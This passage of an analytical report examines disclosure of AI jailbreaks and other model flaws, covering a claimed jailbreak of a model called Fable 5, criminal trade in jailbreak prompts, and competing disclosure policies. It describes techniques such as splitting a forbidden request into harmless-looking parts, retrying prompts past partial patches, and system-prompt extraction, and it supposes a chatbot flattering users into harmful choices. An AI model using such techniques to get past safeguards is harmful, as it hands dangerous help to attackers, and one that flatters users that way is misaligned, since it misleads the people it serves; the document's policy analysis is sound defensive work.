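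These complaints come from one side, but the demand for data is partly reasonable. Researchers could use thousands of failed attempts to study what a classifier blocks, and those attempts would reveal little that is dangerous. Successful attempts are riskier to release because they include working prompts and sometimes harmful answers. Anthropic could have released only the failed attempts, though this might not have satisfied Pliny.

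### The claim to have broken Fable 5

Fable 5 was already controversial when Pliny posted. Anthropic had restricted the model's help with developing advanced language models without making the restriction visible to users. According to Fortune (2026), the company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, then apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. The dispute helps explain why some users welcome people who probe models for hidden rules.

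Pliny said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted several screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt. He said his most effective method was to split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts and combine the results.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the example outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

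The first reply doesn't necessarily mean that Pliny faked anything, because he could have mistaken Claude Opus 4.8's answers for Fable 5's. Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, and Infobae reports that Pliny's method also used a modified version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic can check its logs to see which model answered, but someone looking at a screenshot can't.

Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the remaining answers were harmless. Harmless answers can become more useful when combined, so a grader would have to assess the combined result and compare it with what a person could find by searching. Neither side has published such a comparison. Anthropic's review of recent use is weaker evidence against this method than against others, because a request split into innocent-looking parts would also be hard to recognize in the records.

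Other researchers later got some harmful answers from Fable 5, so it would not be surprising if Pliny had limited success in June. FAR.AI's fixed prompts did not test his approach. He probably got past some of the model's refusals, but nobody has shown that he got past the classifiers to obtain something dangerous.

Pliny's post appeared in the same week as Amazon's private report, but only the private report led to the model's suspension.

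### Whether publication forces a fix

Software researchers who published full details of flaws hoped to push vendors to release patches, and to warn users who could protect themselves in the meantime. Publicity does get AI companies' attention. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC asked about the jailbreaks, and Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and answered questions about them within days.

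A published prompt also often stops working. VentureBeat reports that people could paste Pliny's GPT-4o prompt into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. The companies whose models failed against the 2023 suffixes blocked the published strings within about a month. But Pliny said in the same interview that, to his knowledge, no company had fully patched any of his jailbreaks. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could get it to work again with a few retries or small changes to the wording.

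Both accounts can be true. Suppose an update makes an attack harder by cutting a prompt's success rate from 80 percent to 20 percent. If tries are independent, someone who tries the prompt twice has a 64 percent chance of seeing two refusals and may conclude that the company has fixed the problem. Someone who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

Pliny's claim dates from 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added many of their present safeguards. Even then, he found some systems much harder to jailbreak than others. He named DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot as difficult because their strict filters wiped the whole conversation. The wide gaps between vendors on FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard also suggest that how long a published technique keeps working depends on the vendor.

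Publication can't force a company to fix something it doesn't accept as a flaw. Anthropic announced no change in response to Pliny's June 10 post. It announced a classifier against Amazon's jailbreak only after the government had intervened. Publication could achieve even less for GPT-OSS, because OpenAI can't update copies that have already been downloaded.

### Who can act on the warning

Defenders can act on a software vulnerability report. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers do from the same report. Two iPhone cases from 2026 show how defenders can benefit, both when a patch is possible and when it isn't.

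Researchers at the security company Calif had demonstrated a jailbreak of a new iPhone by October 16. (On a phone, a jailbreak removes Apple's restrictions on what the owner can install.) Ten days later, Apple released an update that fixed most of the flaws involved, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). Apple may have had more than ten days to work on the fixes, since Calif may have reported the bugs before its demonstration. Calif gained public credit without publishing the technical details, and iPhone owners could protect themselves by installing the update.

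In the other case, the chips of older iPhones, including the iPhone 11, had a flaw that no software update can repair. Sims reports in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* that researchers published it anyway. An attacker needs physical access to the phone, so owners could still use the warning by keeping a vulnerable phone away from strangers or replacing it with a newer model.

| Published flaw | What the vendor can do | What the people at risk can do |
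|---|---|---|
| Bugs in iPhone software | Release an update | Install it |
| Flaw in an older iPhone chip | Correct it in newer chips | Guard the phone or replace it |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Block it for all users at once | Usually nothing |
| Jailbreak of a downloadable model | Protect its own service and later versions | Usually nothing |

The last two rows differ from the first two because the person using a jailbreak is the attacker. If someone uses a jailbreak to plan a cyberattack on a hospital, its patients can't protect themselves by changing their own chatbots' settings. A published prompt injection is closer to a software flaw, because users can disconnect an assistant from their mail until the company fixes the flaw.

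Other developers and companies choosing a chatbot can still act on news of a jailbreak, but neither group needs the prompt to be public.

### Whether criminals reuse public jailbreaks

ZeroFox, a firm that sells intelligence on online threats, searched criminal forums and chat channels in the week after Fable 5's release. Its *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a Telegram user who claimed on June 8 to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8. A user on a criminal forum said others were selling cheap jailbreak prompts through Telegram. ZeroFox found no Telegram offers of a jailbreak for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

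On June 10, the day of Pliny's post, a Russian-speaking user of another forum claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt, and shared a demonstration, explanatory notes and a complete jailbreak file. ZeroFox does not link the file to Pliny, and its report does not establish whether the file worked or how the user found the method. If the user copied Pliny's work, it had reached a criminal forum within a day, but if the user found a method independently, keeping Pliny's method secret would have protected the model less than it seems.

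The offers show demand for jailbreaks, but they are weak evidence of successful attacks. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and ZeroFox warns that it can't always verify its information independently. The trade in cheap prompts is also hard to interpret, since free ones are easy to find. Buyers may be paying for convenience, or free prompts may no longer work well on the models buyers want to use.

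There is better evidence that criminals use the same kinds of technique. The Latent Space notes refer to real attacks that Anthropic disclosed, in which one jailbroken AI agent divided malicious work among other agents. The notes also claim that Pliny had predicted this method 11 months earlier. If so, his warning was accurate, but that doesn't show that the attackers learned from him or that developers could have prevented the attacks by heeding it.

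### How much of a jailbreak to publish

The best argument for the communities is that private reporting often fails, as it did when Barton-Cooper wrote to xAI. A published jailbreak prompt lets anyone check a company's safety claims without its permission. Pliny told VentureBeat that he considers this a public service and that it helps companies do their job. By then he had received warnings but had never been banned.

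However, publishing a working prompt helps attackers immediately, while the people at risk can do almost nothing in response. A public notice that leaves out the prompt, as in a graded release, would put much of the same pressure on a company.

Defenders of full publication can cite Fable 5 in reply. If others can't test the prompt, a company can deny the claim and readers can't check who is right. An independent evaluator could solve this by testing the prompt privately and publishing the result, but a pseudonymous jailbreaker may have trouble getting one to cooperate. Publishing a prompt does little harm if it unlocks only mild material, such as the explicit lyrics and attempts to diagnose X-rays that VentureBeat gave as examples for the GPT-4o prompt. But publishing one that unlocks expert help with weapons or cyberattacks is much harder to defend, even if the company has ignored the finder.

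### The jailbreak Pliny said he would withhold

In his July 24 post, Pliny moved closer to coordinated disclosure because he wanted to prevent governments from taking more models away from their users, as had happened with Fable 5 the month before.

The claim still rests on his word, and no vendor appears to have confirmed it publicly. It is unclear which companies he told, if any, and whether he has since published the jailbreak.

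Secrecy might not have prevented another ban, since Amazon's report had also been private. But a universal jailbreak does not automatically keep a model off the market, as the launch of GPT-5.6 had shown earlier in July.

Confidentiality could also lower the jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's draft severity scale, but only if a "trusted reporter" keeps the secret. Anthropic does not define that term and might hesitate to apply it to an anonymous person famous for publishing prompts.

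Pliny could have made the claim easier to check later without revealing the jailbreak before the embargo ended. A finder can publish a cryptographic hash of a prompt, a short code computed from its text, and release the prompt after the embargo. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the finder had that exact prompt when the hash was published. The hash would not show that the prompt had worked, so Pliny would also have needed the vendor or an evaluator to test it while the same model and safeguards were still in use.

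## Transluce's 2026 policy: separate rules for separate kinds of flaw

On August 27, 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a disclosure policy that divides flaws into two kinds. It generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first and publishes them within 60 days. For other unwanted behaviour, such as flattery or deception, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer. This division works for most flaws but poorly for universal jailbreaks, which Transluce lists as security vulnerabilities although its definition covers only flaws with a feasible fix.

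### Two categories and a 60-day limit

Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely considered undesirable. Malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Ordinary software bugs generally qualify, and so does a "small minority of safeguard weaknesses", mainly universal jailbreaks and those that get a model to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

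Transluce calls the second category behavioural flaws and expects it to include most of the problems it studies. Its examples include hate speech, manipulation, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested). Transluce decides whether to give the developer advance notice by considering whether a specific fix exists and whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period. It also considers whether secrecy would protect the public, or whether publication would help people choose safer products without being of much use to attackers.

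The 60 days are a maximum, so a developer may get less time. The limit applies only to systems already available to the public, so flaws found before a model's release have no fixed disclosure date. Transluce and a developer can agree to extend the limit if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. The policy sets no limit on extensions, so a slow but willing developer could receive several.

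If a security vulnerability may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their developers and the companies that host them. Including hosting companies is sensible because a developer's fix may not reach them, as the repeated-word attack on Azure suggested. But these warnings are optional, so a developer with the same weakness can't assume that it will hear from Transluce.

### When Transluce can depart from its rules

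Transluce can withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially about released model weights that nobody can patch. It can also hold back some attack prompts for testing the remedy later.

Another exception lets Transluce skip advance notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to offer researchers legal protection, and lets Transluce avoid announcing its work in advance to a company that might sue. But the exception could apply to many companies. Piao and colleagues' 2025 figures imply that only about a fifth of the 264 AI vendors they surveyed had a published policy with a safe harbor. If Transluce skipped notice for all the others, their users would lose the protection of a private report because of legal terms they had no part in writing.

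The broadest exception is for work under contract. A developer may require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return for special access, and that agreement can prevent Transluce from following the policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to respect the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. The 60-day limit is therefore most dependable for flaws that Transluce finds without the developer's help.

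Such contracts may become more common. On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published an open letter asking all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators. The letter has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. If companies agree, their contracts with evaluators will largely determine what the evaluators can publish and when.

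### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that the Forum published on December 4, 2025. According to Transluce, the requirement is that evaluators publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during these evaluations. That description includes no deadline or categories of flaw, so the 60-day limit and the exceptions appear to be Transluce's own choices. Another evaluator could presumably comply with a 90-day limit or with no fixed deadlines.

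Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so its compliance with AEF-1 is also not an outside endorsement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. He argues that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation.

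These complaints about independence are also relevant to Transluce's rule on extensions. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree to a longer embargo or to accept the developer's view that a flaw is minor. This weakness in the rule isn't evidence that Transluce has given in to anyone. Transluce could reduce the risk by setting a maximum extension and stating in each publication how long the embargo lasted and why.

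### A universal jailbreak with no lasting fix

Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak that makes a hosted model give detailed help with cyberattacks. The developer can train a classifier to block the technique, but nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness. Whether the jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability under the policy depends on what "fix" means. If blocking the technique and its close variants is enough, most universal jailbreaks of hosted models qualify. If a fix has to remove the cause, almost none qualify, and the definition excludes the flaws Transluce gives as examples.

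Transluce probably intends the looser meaning. Its rules on behavioural flaws contrast a feasible fix with an unsolved problem "for which near-term mitigation is not feasible", which suggests that a mitigation would count as a fix. On this reading, the policy works well for a hosted model. Transluce would tell the developer, test the new classifier with the prompts it had held back, and publish by day 60. If the developer had done nothing by then, Transluce could still announce that the safeguards had failed and use the information-hazard exception to withhold the method.

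The looser meaning doesn't solve the problem for models whose weights anyone can download, because there may be no feasible mitigation for copies on other people's computers. Under Transluce's definition, the jailbreak would then count as a behavioural flaw, for which it promises neither advance notice nor a 60-day limit. But the developer and companies that host the model could still protect their own services if someone warned them. Transluce would probably warn them despite this definition, because it lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities without excluding those of open models.

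The condition also requires Transluce to judge whether a fix is feasible before hearing from the developer who would have to make it. Nobody had a complete fix for Spectre when Horn reported it in June 2017, and the chip makers needed private notice to prepare even partial mitigations. If Horn had needed to show that a fix was feasible first, he might have seen no reason to wait before publishing. Transluce could avoid this problem by deciding whether to notify a developer based on the flaw's severity, and how long to wait based on the prospects for a remedy.

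### A model that flatters users into harmful choices

Under Transluce's policy, a chatbot has a behavioural flaw if it flatters people so much that it encourages harmful decisions, because the harm doesn't depend on a malicious actor. For example, the chatbot might praise someone's courage when they say they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine or put all their savings into a friend's business.

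If the flattery began with a recent update, the developer might be able to restore the previous version within days, so a short private notice could be worthwhile. If every version behaves this way, fixing it may take months of training, with an uncertain result, and a 60-day embargo would probably end before a fix was ready.

Secrecy has little benefit in either case because publication gives attackers almost nothing to use. Users who learn of the problem can discount the praise or ask someone else for advice. An embargo would leave them relying on a chatbot that Transluce knows to be unreliable. Early publication therefore seems better here, although a similar embargo would protect people from a dangerous jailbreak.

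Transluce should still consider giving the developer a few days to check the evidence, because the two may disagree about which version Transluce tested or how many of the answers were harmful. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) discusses a similar difficulty with spam filters. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed email is of little use, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting.

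Transluce puts flattery in the same category as extremism and the sexual grooming of minors, which are riskier to publish because malicious people might benefit from details of how to produce them. Transluce decides case by case, so it can delay publication, but a developer can't predict from the category alone how much notice it will get.

### Giving someone else the last word

Transluce's policy gives developers no way to appeal its decisions. Cattell and colleagues would give disputes to an independent panel. Their process, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, begins with a model card, in which the vendor would describe the model's intent, including measurable targets where possible, and its scope, including known limitations. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. For example, a vendor might promise that its malware detector would wrongly flag only 0.1 percent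 of harmless files and miss no more than 10 percent of malicious ones. A finder could then report a failure to meet those targets.

The finder submits examples of the model's behaviour and explains how they contradict the card. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is a flaw. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to the panel. If the vendor argues that the examples are unrepresentative, the panel can ask for the vendor's data and review anything too sensitive to show the finder. A decision in the finder's favour would officially recognise the flaw and start the vendor's work on a remedy. Vendors would also retest later versions, because retraining can bring back an old flaw.

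This would help in a dispute about the flattering chatbot if its card promised honest advice. But the vendor writes the card, and can exclude known problems that it can't or doesn't intend to resolve within the next year. A vendor could therefore state that its model is vulnerable to universal jailbreaks and reject every report of one. Customers would at least learn of the weakness, but vendors that promised less would face fewer valid complaints.

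Cattell and colleagues propose two safeguards against this. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some task, that use would be in scope even if the vendor had not planned for it. The panel could also recommend publishing an out-of-scope problem if the potential harm justified it. They set no deadline for the vendor or the panel, so a dispute could still leave a finder waiting indefinitely.

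### Mindgard's ninety days, or thirty

Mindgard has a clearer rule on what counts as a remedy. It accepts filters, a stronger system prompt or changes to how a product retrieves data, and judges them by how well they resist attack. If simple changes to a prompt get past a mitigation, Mindgard may refuse to close the case. It will consider allowing extra time for retraining if the vendor protects users with interim defences. This rule would handle the hosted jailbreak better than Transluce's definition does, because Mindgard can accept a filter without claiming that it removes the cause.

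The policy is less clear about the deadline. It states a 90-day limit, but its detailed timeline has Mindgard publishing 30 days after the first report. Extensions are generally for up to 30 days and renewable, so two full extensions would bring the total to 90, but the policy doesn't explain the figures this way. Mindgard published its Kimi findings 47 days after its first email to Moonshot, which had not replied.

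If a vendor doesn't respond, Mindgard may publish. It may also bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC after trying to contact the vendor at least three times over 30 days or more. The coordinator would help the two sides communicate, but Mindgard's executives would still decide whether to publish.

### Shared coordinators and unanswered questions

A finder who knows that a flaw affects several companies may need a coordinator from the start. In 2025 Longpre, Appel and colleagues proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would keep a public record of known flaws and what developers did about them. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) quotes Longpre's complaint that finders either email a developer and hear nothing or shame it on social media, and that neither ensures a repair. The team also proposed a standard report form and safe harbors against both lawsuits and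 account bans. Protection against bans matters because a company can end a researcher's work by closing an account, without going to court. The Stanford HAI article gives no deadline and no procedure for disputes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give their clearinghouse more authority. It would check finders' identities, grade jailbreaks with help from outside specialists, and set a limited embargo that allows reasonable time for a repair. Participating developers would fund the rewards. The rewards could discourage finders from selling jailbreaks to criminals, but the funding would make the clearinghouse partly dependent on the companies affected by its decisions. The clearinghouse could protect its independence by fixing developers' contributions in advance, so that no company could cut its payment after a decision it disliked.

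Under the proposed interim appeals process, a company would need its leaders' approval to overrule the independent expert, and would have to count such decisions in published statistics. The company could still reject a finding, but outsiders could see how often it did so.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more tentative approach in 2025. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* summarises their joint work on how far cybersecurity methods could help with AI safeguards. They distinguished between bounties and disclosure programmes for people who get past safeguards, and drew partly on AISI's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents, according to the trade publication Professional Security.

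Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the two agencies' main principles. A programme should have a clear scope, the developer should deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports should be easy to track and reproduce. The agencies also warned that triage could take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't make a model safe by itself. They left open the questions on which a finder and a vendor are most likely to disagree: how developers should mitigate weaknesses, how companies should handle attacks that work on several models, and how public the programmes should be.

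| Policy or proposal | Who sets the deadline | If there is no fix | Who settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Transluce, at up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities, or longer by agreement | Publishes, but can withhold dangerous details | Transluce |
| Cattell and colleagues | Nobody | The vendor can exclude a known flaw from the model's scope | Independent panel |
| Longpre and colleagues, 2025, as described by Stanford HAI | Not stated | A public record of the developer's response | Not stated |
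| NCSC and AISI, as described by Infosecurity Magazine | Not stated | Left open | Not stated |
| Mindgard | Mindgard, with both 90 and 30 days in its policy | Publishes, with possible extensions for retraining | Mindgard's executives |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | The clearinghouse, for a reasonable but unspecified period | Embargo ends, but full prompts and harmful output stay secret | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |

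### Which ideas people have adopted

Transluce and Mindgard could adopt their policies without anyone else's consent, but those policies bind only their own staff. Proposals that require vendors to give up control have made less progress. Cattell and colleagues planned to test their process, including the independent panel, at the hacker conference DEF CON 32. Two years after Cattell and colleagues' paper, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that developers were still grading jailbreaks themselves.

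The report form proposed by Longpre and colleagues led to FLARE-AI. Through its link to CERT/CC, FLARE-AI gives finders part of what the proposed centre would offer. Anthropic's open channel meets some of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demands, but only for cyber jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic launched bounties before the British agencies published their principles, so those programmes are not evidence that the companies adopted the principles.

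A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, may have a wider effect. It requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne, which sells disclosure services, expects countries to implement the standard nationally by late 2026. Compliance is not legally required in itself, but auditors and customers may come to expect it. The standard could give finders a contact at some vendors that now have none, but a vendor's policy can still exclude jailbreaks.

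### The case for ordinary security rules

Some security specialists doubt that AI needs a separate system. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argued that finding AI vulnerabilities is very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. He added that every system has vulnerabilities, so companies should prepare to receive reports of them. Bugcrowd sells this kind of service, but Jonathan Spring of the US cybersecurity agency CISA also wanted AI vulnerabilities handled within the existing system.

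Their argument against separate rules is stronger than it may look, because ordinary security rules, such as CERT/CC's, already allow for flaws with no quick fix. Those rules would require a private report of the hosted jailbreak, a deadline, and publication without the dangerous details. Nobody would first have to decide whether the jailbreak was a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw. Separate categories give a vendor another way to dispute a report, and a second reporting system could leave finders unsure where to send their reports.

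At the same workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, argued that AI evaluations are more complex. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports her view that because AI systems behave probabilistically, it is hard to identify precisely what harm they cause and how, and therefore hard to mitigate that harm. But this is mainly a reason to ask for repeated tests and to allow for imperfect remedies. Mindgard allows for imperfect remedies within a fairly conventional disclosure policy.

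Ordinary rules work much less well for the flattering chatbot. They are designed for cases where an attacker might exploit early publication and a patch will later protect users. Here there may be no attacker, and a warning can protect users before the developer changes anything. Transluce's separate category is most useful for flaws like this because it allows publication without an embargo that would mainly keep the warning from the people at risk.
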